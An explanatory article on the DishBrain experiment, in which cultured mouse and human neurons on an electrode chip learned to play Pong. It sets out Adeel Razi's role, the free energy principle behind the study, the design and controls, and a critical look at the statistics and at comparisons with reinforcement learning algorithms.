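# Adeel Razi and the DishBrain experiment: neurons in a dish learning to play Pong

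## The experiment, Razi's part in it and the theory behind it

DishBrain is a laboratory system in which living brain cells on an electrode chip move the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that human and mouse neurons kept the ball in play longer as a session went on, with apparent learning within five minutes, while the controls did not improve. Adeel Razi, a computational neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, is one of the paper's ten authors.

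The cells are cortical neurons, either taken from the outer layer of the brain or grown to resemble the cells found there. A neuron communicates by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to other neurons. The connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with activity. Neurons continue to do this outside a body if they have warmth and nutrients. The mouse cells in the study came from the cortex of embryos. The human cells came from donated skin cells that biologists had turned back into stem cells and then into neurons. The cells were spread over chips, and the population on one chip, around 800,000 cells in the mouse case, is called a culture. The cells in a culture grew fibres toward one another and began to fire spontaneously in synchronised bursts. This took about two weeks for mouse cells and, depending on the method, two to ten weeks for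 human cells.

The chip is a multielectrode array, a surface covered with tiny electrodes. These detect the voltage change when a nearby neuron fires and can also deliver pulses that make neurons fire. In *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the technology from glass plates with 60 electrodes to chips like the one used in DishBrain, which has about 26,000 electrodes.

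Because the same chip records from the cells and stimulates them, an experimenter can choose whether their firing affects the stimulation. In an open loop, the stimulation follows a schedule whatever the cells do, like a heater on a timer. In a closed loop, the cells' firing changes the stimulation they receive next, as a thermostat's reading changes what the heater does. Pong needs a closed loop. Firing in some parts of the chip moves the paddle, and the cells then receive pulses that depend on whether the paddle hits the ball.

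### From a start-up to a paper in *Neuron*

The project began at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. Kahn (2020) reported in *A startup is building computer chips using human neurons* that Hon Weng Chong, a former medical doctor, and Andy Kitchen started looking into hybrids of neurons and computers around 2018. They formally founded the company in June 2019 with about $610,000 in seed money from the venture firm Blackbird. They were interested in artificial general intelligence, and Chong reasoned that they should use neurons because the only known general intelligence runs on them. They chose Pong because the AI company DeepMind had used it among its first Atari demonstrations in 2013. Chong expected the neurons to master the game by the end of 2020.

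The scientific inspiration came from Takuya Isomura, a researcher in Japan who had shown in 2015 that cultured cortical neurons could learn to separate mixed signals, somewhat as a listener picks out one voice in a noisy room. Isomura had studied under Karl Friston, the University College London neuroscientist whose theory the DishBrain team later set out to test. Friston, who was not yet affiliated with the company, saw a demonstration in early 2020 and praised it. By 2022 he was the paper's last author.

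The team posted a first version on bioRxiv, a server for biology manuscripts not yet peer reviewed, in December 2021. *Neuron* received the manuscript in March 2022, accepted it at the end of August and published it online on 12 October. A follow-up, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), compared the cultures with game-playing algorithms limited to 70 training episodes, about the number of rallies a culture plays in one session. The company also turned the idea into a product, a "biological computer" called the CL1. Thought Economics, introducing an interview with Chong, dates its commercial launch to 2025 and reports that its neurons learned the shooting game Doom in early 2026.

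Several authors declared financial interests connected with the work. Brett Kagan, the lead author, is a Cortical Labs employee, and he and Kitchen hold shares in the company and an interest in related patents. Forough Habibollahi and Moein Khajehnejad received company funding for work connected with the paper. The contributor list credits only Kagan, Habibollahi and Khajehnejad with formal analysis, so everyone who analysed the data had a financial tie to the company. That is a reason to check the statistics carefully, though not to dismiss them, and Kagan and colleagues deposited the recordings, gameplay data and analysis code in a public archive so that others can do so. Cortical Labs overstates the result on its website, where it tells customers that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong"; the wording in the paper's abstract is "apparent learning".

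### Razi's role and his plans

Razi declared no interest in the company. In an interview for CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that had named him one of its Global Scholars, he described DishBrain as a collaboration between industry and academia (Do, 2023). He said he provided academic leadership and computational expertise, including the project's theoretical framework.

The author contributions at the end of the paper support part of this. Kagan and colleagues list Razi under conceptualization, which he shares with Kagan, Kitchen and Friston, and under review and editing. The theoretical framework fits well under conceptualization, and the paper cites a 2020 article by Razi, Friston and others among its sources for the claim that self-organising systems minimise free energy. It is less clear where his computational expertise fits, because his initials are missing from methodology,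 software and formal analysis, and only Kagan is listed under supervision. Contribution lists are crude, and in the interview Razi was talking about a continuing project, not one paper. Still, he is best seen as one of four people who conceived the study, not as someone who built the system, ran the sessions or analysed the results.

Razi next wanted a culture that could learn several tasks. He told Do that artificial neural networks suffer from "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that a network trained on one task and then on a second loses the first, which people mostly do not. He planned to test whether cultures share people's resistance to this and, if so, to find the biological mechanisms behind it and copy them into better AI. A computing platform that ran on brain cells was much further off. He called it "futuristic sci-fi stuff" and gave 2040 as the date on the roadmap. Teaching a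 culture several tasks is also hard, since the Pong cultures did not reliably retain even one skill from day to day and appeared to relearn the game in each session.

Australia's intelligence community funded this work. Musto (2023), in *Australian DishBrain researchers receive more than $400K to merge AI*, reported the award on 21 July 2023. Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding* puts the sum at almost A$600,000, awarded through the Office of National Intelligence's National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants, and lists Razi as leader and Cortical Labs as collaborator. The case for funding was that self-driving vehicles, autonomous drones and similar machines would, according to Razi, need to keep learning throughout their working lives. He said the grant would help scale up the technology until it became "a viable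 replacement for in silico computing" (computing on silicon chips). This was a bolder claim than he had made to CIFAR five months earlier, and this time he gave no date.

His later public comments are more guarded. *From AI to living computers*, a Monash Lens account of a panel discussion in Melbourne, reports his view that ethical oversight must come before innovation in this field. It also describes him as still collaborating with Cortical Labs.

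### The experiments of 2008

Cultured neurons had steered things before DishBrain. Yaron and colleagues credit Steve Potter's group in the United States with the idea of the "animat", a simulated animal whose movements depend on a cultured network and whose surroundings are conveyed to the network through electrical stimulation. Later cultures controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. The closest predecessors are two 2008 papers by Zenas Chao, Douglas Bakkum and Potter, only one of which involved living cells.

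*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) describes the training method in full. The network was a computer simulation of 1,000 neurons and 50,000 connections, modelled on real cultures. It controlled an animat, or artificial animal, which moved within a disc of radius 50 units and had to reach and stay within a central circle of radius 5. Every five seconds the network received a short sequence of pulses that encoded which quarter of the disc the animat was in. The program then located the centre of the firing on the electrode grid over the next tenth of a second and converted that position into a step.

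If the step went inward, the network got random background pulses, which had helped keep its connections stable in earlier work. If the step went outward, the program gave it five seconds of training with paired pulses at two electrodes, drawing the second electrode and the delay from 660 combinations. The program added a copy of a combination to the pool if it improved the next step, making it more likely to be drawn again, and removed a copy if it made the next step worse. The animat learned to head for the centre, and it recovered when the experimenters changed the mapping from location to stimulation. The choice of stimuli mattered, as did the program's ability to select from many of them based on the animat's performance.

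In *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network* (2008), Bakkum, Chao and Potter applied the approach to living cortical cells. Patterned training stimuli brought the culture within tens of minutes to activity states that the experimenters had chosen in advance. According to a review by Yaron and colleagues, including Chao, the cultures guided an animat toward predefined areas.

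Given this, one sentence in the DishBrain paper does not hold up as a general claim to priority. Kagan and colleagues write that neurons in animals adapt to stimuli all the time, but that theirs is the first work to establish this in a dish "for a goal-directed behavior". The full title of the Bakkum paper ends "in a goal-directed learning task". Kagan and colleagues cite both 2008 papers as evidence that closed loops change networks, but they name Isomura's open-loop work as the closest precedent for their test of the theory. They also claim the first "synthetic biological intelligence" device to adapt in real time, which is difficult to dispute because they define the term themselves.

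Besides human cells, DishBrain added a different kind of teaching signal. In the 2008 experiment, a program outside the network searched for stimuli that pushed that particular network toward the desired behaviour. In the main DishBrain experiments, every culture got the same two responses, an orderly burst after a hit and a disorderly one after a miss. With no program searching for better stimuli, any improvement had to come from the cells. The choice of those two responses came from Friston's theory.

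### The free energy principle and the prediction

Friston's free energy principle is a theory of how anything that keeps itself organised, from a cell to a brain, stays distinct from its surroundings. Such a system behaves as though it had a model of what causes its sensory input, and it changes in ways that keep the input unsurprising under that model. The system need not know it has a model. In a culture of neurons, the model would just be the pattern of connections and firing.

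Variational free energy puts a number on this:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is an observation, such as a pulse at a certain electrode, s is the hidden state of the world behind it, such as the position of the ball, and p denotes the model's probabilities. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. It is zero when p(o) is 1 and grows without limit as the observation becomes less probable. In the first term, p(s|o) is the ideal conclusion about the hidden state, which Bayes' rule would give after the observation, and q(s) is the system's actual conclusion. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is the sum, over all states, of q(s) times the logarithm of q(s)/p(s|o).

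The divergence is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, ln(p(s|o)/q(s)) is at most p(s|o)/q(s) − 1. Weighting both sides by q(s) and summing over s shows that the negative of the divergence is at most 1 − 1 = 0. F is the surprise plus the divergence, so it is never less than the surprise, and it equals the surprise only when q(s) matches the ideal conclusion exactly. This bound is useful because surprise is often intractable to compute directly, as p(o) requires a sum over every possible state of the world. F can be rewritten as the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s,o), which requires only the system's own conclusion and its model.

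An invented example shows what the two terms do. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be high or low, and a pulse arrives at an upper electrode with probability 0.9 if the ball is high and 0.1 if it is low. The overall probability of a pulse is 0.5, so its surprise is ln 2, about 0.69. A system that ignores the pulse and still gives "high" a 50 per cent chance has a free energy of about 1.20. Updating to the correct 90 per cent lowers this to 0.69. Changing the belief again cannot lower F further, because F cannot go below the surprise, which is fixed once the pulse has arrived.

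A system can reduce its surprise in two ways. It can improve its model, so that similar pulses surprise it less in future, or it can act on the world so that more predictable pulses arrive. The extension of the theory to action is called active inference. Isomura's cultures had only the first option, because in an open loop nothing the cells do affects what comes next. DishBrain gave its cells the second option as well.

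The feedback after a miss rules out the first option. If each pulse can land on any of eight electrodes with equal probability, even the best possible model has an average surprise of ln 8, about 2.08, and learning about the pulses cannot reduce it. After a hit, all eight electrodes fire together in a fixed rhythm, and a model that gives this pattern a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of only about 0.11. A culture that minimises free energy can therefore avoid the random pulses only by firing so that the paddle meets the ball. Kagan and colleagues hypothesised that, without any reward or instruction about the game, the cells would change their activity to avoid the states that lead to unpredictable stimulation, and that an observer would see this as control of the paddle.

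This argument goes beyond the formula for F, which applies to an observation that has already arrived, whereas avoiding a miss depends on observations still to come. Active inference adds the assumption that systems choose the actions after which they expect free energy to be lowest. Kagan and colleagues concede in their discussion that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour. The experiment therefore tests the free energy principle together with two assumptions: that systems choose actions in this way, and that a few hundred thousand cells in a flat layer can form expectations about a ball at all.

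## How the neurons were connected to the game

To test that prediction, the team had to convert the ball's position into electrical pulses and the culture's firing into paddle movements, fast enough for each to influence the other. They made many of their design choices to suit what the cells could tolerate and what the chip could do, and others to fix faults they found in pilot studies.

### The cells and the chip

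Kagan and colleagues prepared neurons in three ways. For the mouse cultures, they took cells from the front part of the cortex of embryos about two weeks into gestation. They began experiments around day ten in culture, when the cells first fired in synchrony.

The main method for making human neurons, dual SMAD inhibition, is much slower. It uses two chemicals to block signals that would turn stem cells into other tissues, and it produces cortical neurons along with the glial cells that support them. The cells grew for about a month before the team placed them on the chip, around a million at a time. The team first saw synchronised bursts on day 73 and began experiments around day 80.

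A faster way to make human neurons uses a virus to insert a gene called NGN2 into stem cells, which turns them directly into neurons. These neurons became active between days 14 and 24, and the team used them only in the last part of the study, which compared feedback schedules. Most of them are excitatory, meaning their spikes make other neurons more likely to fire, and few are inhibitory, which has the opposite effect. These cultures may also have been much smaller. The NGN2 protocol lists 100,000 neurons and 25,000 supporting cells, although the general instructions give about a million cells per chip. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* justifies using several cell sources on the grounds that this helps show whether a result holds across species and preparations.

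The chip, a commercial model called the MaxOne, has about 26,000 platinum electrodes in an area of 8 square millimetres. It can record from only 1,024 of them at once, taking 20,000 readings a second from each. In theory the hardware allows 32 stimulating electrodes, but the team could not control that many independently when they were close together, so they used eight.

In early tests, cells survived an hour of pulses of up to 3,000 mV, far stronger than any used in the game. They did not tolerate tests longer than an hour and a half, probably because the dish warmed up and its liquid evaporated. Game sessions lasted 20 minutes.

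### From the ball to the cells

While the ball is in play, the program sends pulses to one of the eight electrodes at a time. The choice of electrode depends on how far the ball is above or below the paddle. The pulse rate depends on how far across the court the ball is, rising in a straight line from 4 Hz (four pulses a second) at the far wall to 40 Hz at the paddle's wall:

rate = 4 + 36x

Here x is the fraction of the court the ball has crossed, from 0 at the far wall to 1 at the paddle's wall. Kagan and colleagues chose this combination of place and rate partly because it resembles how a rodent's cortex handles touch from the whiskers. They set the pulses at 75 mV to avoid forcing a neuron to fire when it was in a state that resisted firing.

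Which electrode is active depends on the ball's position relative to the paddle, so the task is simpler than it sounds. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a sceptical essay on Cortical Labs' work, points out that a programmer could write the whole strategy as a single conditional statement: if an "above" electrode is active, move up. But a culture starts without that rule, and its wiring doesn't necessarily connect the "above" electrodes with upward movement.

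The comparison with game-playing algorithms included a version meant to copy this input as closely as possible. It gave the algorithm two whole numbers, one from 1 to 8 for the ball's height and one from 4 to 40 for its distance. The match was not exact. As described, the first number gave the ball's height on the court, so the algorithm had no information about where its own paddle was, whereas the cultures' pulses already took the paddle into account. That made the algorithm's problem harder than the cultures'. (Another version did supply the paddle's position.)

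### From the cells to the paddle

Of the 1,024 recording electrodes, 626 lie in the sensory region, around the eight stimulating electrodes. Only the other 398 affect the paddle. They form four blocks, two for "up" (motor region 1) and two for "down" (motor region 2), with one of each on either side of the chip. The program counts a spike when the voltage departs from its background level by six times the usual noise. Every 10 milliseconds it adds up the spikes, moves the paddle up or down depending on which motor region was more active, and advances the ball. A spike changes the stimulation after about 5 milliseconds, and most of that delay comes from the chip's hardware.

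In early pilots, the team placed the motor regions wherever a culture was active. They later fixed the regions in the same place for every culture to see how far the cells would reorganise to suit an arbitrary layout. The labels "up" and "down" are therefore assigned by the program and don't correspond to any anatomy in the dish. *Graph-Based Representation Learning of Neuronal Dynamics and Behavior* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis with Razi as corresponding author, found that neurons did not always behave as their assigned region would suggest, even when a culture was playing at its best.

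Because the regions were fixed, a culture that naturally fired more in its "up" blocks sent the paddle swiftly to the top, whatever the ball was doing. Growing evenly active cultures proved too difficult, so the team multiplied the activity in each region by a correction factor, or gain, to bring it towards a target of 20 Hz. If one region usually fires at 30 Hz and the other at 10 Hz, multiplying the first by two-thirds and the second by two brings both to 20 Hz. The paddle then responds to changes from each region's usual level.

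The published description has the correction factors backwards. According to Kagan and colleagues, activity above 20 Hz received a correction factor greater than 1 and activity below 20 Hz a factor less than 1. Multiplying 30 Hz by 1.5 and 10 Hz by 0.5, for example, would give 45 and 5 Hz, making the imbalance worse. The program most likely divided by these factors, since 30 divided by 1.5 and 10 divided by 0.5 both equal 20, but confirming this would require checking the code. In the main study, the program applied no other weights to the motor activity.

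### What followed a hit or a miss

The team compared three feedback schedules. All three used the same position pulses during play.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | The ball after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 75 mV pulses on all eight electrodes together, at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds | 150 mV pulses at 5 Hz for 4 seconds, at random electrodes and times, then a pause of 4 seconds | New serve in a random direction |
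| Silent | No special signal | No stimulation for a matching period | New serve in a random direction |
| No-feedback | No special signal | No special signal; position pulses continue | Bounces off the wall behind the paddle and plays on |

In the Stimulus condition, the pulses after a miss have twice the voltage of the position pulses. Kagan and colleagues expected this voltage to make nearby neurons fire whatever state they were in, and so to disrupt the culture more. Because the pulses after a miss are both stronger and less predictable, a culture that came to avoid them could be responding to either property.

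The Silent condition is still a closed loop because the silence depends on what the cells did. But it removes both the hit signal and the random pulses, so a difference between Stimulus and Silent cannot show which kind of feedback mattered.

In the No-feedback condition the program still records a miss, but play never stops, so a whole session is in effect one long rally, and the ball's path is predictable from its first direction. The Stimulus condition contains less play, because each miss stops the game for eight seconds if the pause is always four seconds long. At the average of about 69 rallies per session given in the comparison with algorithms, these stops take up about nine minutes of a 20-minute session.

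Kagan and colleagues call the No-feedback condition an open loop, which is not quite right if the position pulses worked as they describe. Moving the paddle changes the ball's position relative to it, and that changes which electrode is active, so the cells' firing would still affect their input from moment to moment. The condition does remove any response to a hit or a miss. Poor play under it would therefore show that cultures need such a response, which is narrower than showing that they need a closed loop.

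### One rally, step by step

Suppose the ball in a Stimulus session is halfway across the court (x = 0.5), approaching the paddle and somewhat above it. One of the electrodes for "above" delivers pulses at 4 + 18 = 22 Hz, or about one every 45 milliseconds. Neurons near that electrode fire, and some of their activity spreads through the culture. If the program counts 12 spikes in motor region 1 and 9 in motor region 2 over the next 10 milliseconds, after the gain correction, it moves the paddle up. The game advances another three or four steps before the next pulse arrives.

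As the paddle rises toward the ball's height, the pulses shift to an electrode that represents a smaller vertical distance between the two. The pulses also speed up, reaching 40 Hz as the ball arrives. When the paddle hits the ball, the position pulses stop for a tenth of a second, during which all eight electrodes fire together ten times at regular intervals.

The ball then travels back and the pulse rate falls. Halfway across, the rate is 22 Hz again, as it was on the way in, so only the change in rate over time distinguishes an approaching ball from a receding one. The ball bounces off the far wall and returns. This time motor region 2 is more active, so the paddle moves down and the ball passes above it, ending the rally with a length of 1. If the paddle had missed on the first approach, the rally would have been an ace, with a length of 0. Random pulses follow for four seconds, then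 four seconds without stimulation, then a new serve.

### False spikes and the pilot studies

Electrodes detect a neuron's spike as a signal measured in microvolts. Stimulation pulses are thousands of times larger, and the chip can record them as spikes. In this game, these false spikes are worse than ordinary noise because the location of each pulse depends on the ball's position. If they register in a suitable motor region, they can move the paddle towards the ball without any neurons.

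The first of three pilots seems to have had this problem. It used a constant 4 Hz signal, with only the choice of electrode conveying the ball's position. The controls appeared to perform, and Kagan and colleagues suspected that the program was counting its own pulses as activity. For the second pilot they introduced "consensus blinding", which discarded the signal whenever more than 15 large spikes appeared at the same instant. (Blinding here means ignoring part of a recording. It has nothing to do with hiding the experimental conditions from researchers.)

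The second pilot also compared six layouts of the motor regions. An algorithm called EXP3 chose a layout for each rally. It gave each layout a weight and chose those with better results more often, but still tried the others in case the cells had changed. The aim was to find a good layout, but the comparison also tested the blinding. On a control chip, which had no neurons, no layout should have done better than another once the false spikes were gone.

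The control chips did show a preference. EXP3 chose layout 0 for them 22.2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for an even split, according to the supplement to the paper by Kagan and colleagues. Layout 0 was the simplest, with activity on the left moving the paddle left and activity on the right moving it right, which made it the most vulnerable to false spikes. The team investigated and found that consensus blinding was failing, particularly when the pulses were faster and varied in rate.

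Its replacement, "command count blinding", ignores all motor activity whenever the program sends a pulse, rather than trying to recognise false spikes by their appearance. This is possible because the program issues every pulse itself. Kagan and colleagues found this method much more reliable. It cannot remove the real spikes that a pulse sets off and that reach a motor region slightly later, and it shouldn't, because a culture has no other way to respond to the ball. But a culture whose connections happened to carry those spikes to the right place would return some balls without having learned anything, so improvement during a session is better evidence of learning than a high score.

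The team used layout 3 for all later work because EXP3 had chosen it most often for the living cultures, 19.3 per cent of the time, and because it allowed for lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as selecting the layout that maximised performance. The pilot only weakly supports that choice. EXP3 also favoured layout 3 for the control chips, at 18.5 per cent, so false spikes may largely explain why it was chosen so often. Layout 2 separated the two groups far better, at 18.5 per cent for cultures and 13.9 per cent for controls. Lateral inhibition is also a poor reason to use layout 3 with the NGN2 cultures, which have few inhibitory neurons. But the later experiments had better blinding and cell-free controls on the same layout.

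The printed loss formula for EXP3 also looks wrong. The algorithm is supposed to minimise the loss, but the formula makes the loss increase with the number of times the paddle returns the ball, so as written it would have favoured layouts that missed more often. As with the gain correction, this is more likely a mistake in the write-up than a fault in the experiment.

The third pilot combined layout 3 with the full 4 to 40 Hz signal. Average rally length in the last 15 minutes of play rose from 0.78 in the first pilot to 0.82 in the second and 0.90 in the third. Kagan and colleagues conclude that more information about the ball improved performance. They may be right, but the motor layout, the gain correction and the blinding also changed between pilots, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the added information.

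Even with the gain correction, rallies tended to be shorter when the two motor regions were more imbalanced during play. Above about one unit on the team's measure of asymmetry, cultures did no better than the controls.

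## How learning was tested and what the scores showed

Kagan and colleagues looked for improvement within a session by comparing the first five minutes of play with minutes 6 to 20. The main experiment had 399 sessions: 101 from 9 mouse cultures, 138 from 11 human cultures and 160 from controls.

### What the controls rule out

The team ran 80 sessions on six chips that held nutrient liquid but no cells. Any improvement there would have to come from the equipment, such as the false spikes that caused problems in the pilot experiments. In another 42 sessions, 20 cultures moved the paddle while receiving no pulses, which showed how well they played through spontaneous firing alone. The remaining 38 sessions ran entirely in software, with random noise moving the paddle.

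None of these controls improved. The noise-driven paddle travelled further than any other but scored about the same as the other controls, so the cultures cannot have improved just by moving the paddle more.

The team also tested a line of human kidney cells that do not fire. These cells cover the electrodes with living tissue, as neurons do, but they showed no improvement either. This check matters because material without neurons might also improve at the game. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite a report that a hydrogel, an inanimate water-rich material, got better at Pong when connected to the game.

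The resting control is weaker than it looks. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* that rest sessions lasted 10 minutes and play sessions lasted 20. If the main experiment used the same session lengths, resting cultures had only 5 minutes to improve after the first interval, while playing cultures had 15.

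### The size of the improvement

Rally length rose significantly in both mouse and human cultures. Aces became rarer and long rallies, meaning more than three hits in a row, became more common. Kagan and colleagues report these changes mainly as t values. A t value is the average change divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 would be unusual if nothing had changed. The averages in the table are approximate readings from the paper's plots, taken from *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*

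| Measure | Chance or early play | Cultures in minutes 6–20 | t, mouse | t, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally length | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 | 6.15 | 10.44 |
| Aces | 50–55% | 48–50% | 2.67 | 5.95 |
| Long rallies | 4–10% | 10–12% | 5.55 | 10.38 |

A simple model turns rally length into something easier to picture. Suppose a culture returns each ball with the same probability h, whatever happened before. A rally of exactly k hits then has probability hᵏ(1 − h), and the mean rally length is

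h / (1 − h)

A rise in mean rally length from 0.8 to 1.05 corresponds to a rise in h, the share of balls the culture returned, from about 44 to about 51 per cent. The model also predicts aces in 49 per cent of rallies at the higher level, which agrees with the plots. A session of about 69 rallies contains roughly 140 balls, so the gain would amount to ten extra returns if it lasted the full 20 minutes.

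The cultures still played poorly, missing about half the balls in a game that a one-line rule might play perfectly. But the improvement was fairly consistent. Dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations for human cultures and 0.61 for mouse cultures. If the gains follow a bell curve, rally length rose in about four out of five human sessions and nearly three out of four mouse sessions.

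Part of the human cultures' improvement came from rising to chance level after starting below it. In the first five minutes, they had shorter rallies than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the noise-driven paddle. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells at first controlled the paddle badly or were perhaps exploring, but they did not test either idea.

Late play is therefore the better comparison. In minutes 6 to 20, both mouse and human cultures had significantly longer rallies than every control. The other measures were less consistent. Human cultures had fewer aces than all three main controls, but mouse cultures did not differ significantly from the cell-free chips in aces. Mouse cultures had more long rallies than all three main controls.

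The paper is inconsistent about long rallies in the human cultures. In the text, Kagan and colleagues report a significant advantage over only the noise-driven paddle. In the figure caption, they first report the same result, but in the next sentence they report an advantage over all three controls. That second sentence was probably meant to describe the mouse cultures, since it matches the text's result for them.

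Human cultures also had slightly longer rallies than mouse cultures. Kagan and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better than rodent ones. The comparison is too uneven to support this, because the cells differed in origin and in how long they had been growing.

The abstract's phrase "within five minutes" is imprecise. Play was better after the first five minutes than during them, but that does not show when the improvement began. In a separate regression, rally length increased with playing time only in the cultures, so the main result at least does not depend on where the team divided the session.

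### Three kinds of feedback

The second experiment compared feedback schedules, with 27 cultures in the Stimulus condition, 17 in Silent and 15 in No-feedback. The team planned three sessions a day for three days for each culture, and analysed 486 sessions in total. They scored each session by the percentage gain in rally length over matched rest, which accounts for cultures whose spontaneous firing already suits the game.

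The three conditions did not differ in the first five minutes. After that, only Stimulus cultures improved significantly (t = 7.48), and they finished ahead of both other groups. This repeats the main result with more cultures, though the same team did the work. It also counts against the explanation that scores rise because the software's gain correction takes a few minutes to settle, since that should have raised the Silent scores too.

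Silent cultures still outscored No-feedback cultures in minutes 6 to 20, but by a smaller margin. This result is hard to interpret. The Silent group did not improve significantly during sessions, so its late advantage is weak evidence that the cells learned anything from silence.

Aces and long rallies changed in the expected direction under Stimulus, but again from a low start. Stimulus cultures had fewer long rallies than either other group in the first five minutes, and later had more than the No-feedback group. The figure caption gives the same statistics for both changes (t = 3.21, p = 0.002), which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

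Scores late in the sessions did not change significantly over the three days. Kagan and colleagues consider this unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. It may also mean that playing shifted the cultures into a temporary state of activity without lasting changes to their connections.

### How far to trust the statistics

Kagan and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance or randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. They justified this by saying that the work took place in controlled environments free of experimenter bias. That is only partly right, because although a program kept score, so nobody could bias the scoring by eye, people still decided which cultures went into which condition. Cultures with stronger or more balanced firing tended to have longer rallies, and without random assignment,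 those cultures could have ended up in one group.

This matters more for the feedback experiment than for the main one, where each session provides its own baseline. The team did hide the condition labels where possible before the final analysis.

A more serious problem is that the published test treated sessions as independent, even though each culture contributed many sessions that shared the same cells and much of the same wiring. For rally length in human-cell cultures, Kagan and colleagues give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This matches a t of 10.44 with 137 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sessions.

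A standard formula estimates how many independent sessions the data are worth:

effective sessions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sessions, m is the average number per culture, and ρ is the correlation between the gains in two sessions from the same culture. The 11 human cultures averaged about 12.5 sessions each, so if ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the denominator would be about 3.3. The 138 human sessions would then be equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the t value would fall from 10.44 to about 5.7. With the same ρ, the 101 mouse sessions would be equivalent to about 33 and t would fall from 6.15 to about 3.5, so both results would still be statistically significant.

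If ρ is 1, the most conservative assumption, each culture counts only once. The human t then drops to about 2.9, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level with 11 cultures, while the mouse t drops to about 1.8, which is not significant with nine. The true correlation is probably well below 1, so the improvement is likely to be real, but it is far less certain than the published p-values suggest.

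Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by using the public archive to calculate ρ, count how many of the 20 cultures improved, and fit a model that treats the culture as the unit of evidence. The session count also needs checking, because nine sessions from each of 59 cultures would make 531, not 486, and the main text does not explain the difference. Reanalysis could not make up for the lack of randomisation, though. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a reanalysis or a replication of the Pong result.

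### The comparison with learning algorithms

In a 2025 follow-up paper, the team tested whether the cultures learn quickly by the standards of AI. Razi wrote it with Kagan, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and two others. They compared DishBrain recordings with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. Each algorithm tries out actions and adjusts an artificial neural network to earn more reward. The team trained each one 150 times from different random starting points, each time for 70 episodes, about as many as in one culture session.

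In the last 15 minutes, or the equivalent stretch of training, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all three algorithms. This held whether the algorithms received a picture of the game, the coordinates of the ball and paddle, or a coarse code for the ball's position. Only the cultures significantly improved their rally length and reduced their aces. But A2C also made significantly more long rallies over time with two of the three inputs, and with the coarse code it finished ahead of the human cultures on that measure.

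Seventy episodes is very little training for algorithms of this kind, and they had barely begun to learn. When Khajehnejad and colleagues trained them on the picture input for tens of thousands of episodes, all three overtook the cultures. The paper's claim is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience, and the cultures did better on that narrow point.

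Matching the number of episodes does not make the comparison fair, though. In the version with coordinates, the algorithms apparently received only the difference between the two latest readings. This shows how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are, so an algorithm could not tell whether the ball was above the paddle. If the description is accurate, this was a severe handicap. A better comparison would be with a very simple learner that receives the same eight position signals as the cells and chooses between up and down, which might need far fewer than 70 rallies to learn.

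Khajehnejad and colleagues also give three different numbers of gameplay sessions (248, 262 and 285), and the human and mouse sessions in their performance comparison add up to 284. These may be different subsets of the data, but the researchers do not say so in the main text. Their study compares DishBrain recordings with software and does not retest whether the cells learn.

### Organoids balancing a pole

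Better outside evidence that neural tissue can learn a task comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The group there used organoids (small three-dimensional pieces of brain-like tissue) grown from mouse stem cells. The task was to keep a virtual pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. An episode ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

Robbins and colleagues chose input and output neurons separately for each organoid instead of using the same fixed regions for all of them. They stimulated individual neurons to see which others responded, then picked two inputs and two outputs, favouring pairs with strong direct connections. They sent training pulses to other neurons, and only between episodes, when the average of the last five attempts fell below the average of the last twenty. The pulses therefore could not move the cart directly, which separated training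 from control more cleanly than in DishBrain, where feedback arrives during the game.

The team compared three training conditions in 15-minute cycles, with 45 minutes of rest in between. Some cycles had no training pulses, and others stimulated five training neurons in random order. In adaptive training, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose pairs of neurons whose stimulation had been followed by better balancing. The 2008 animat experiments had used the same approach.

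A cycle counted as proficient if its better episodes lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1 per cent of results from the best random controller. In the 2024 preprint, 2.3 per cent of cycles without training were proficient, compared with 4.4 per cent with random training and 22.8 per cent with adaptive training. In separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout, 45.4 per cent of cycles were proficient.

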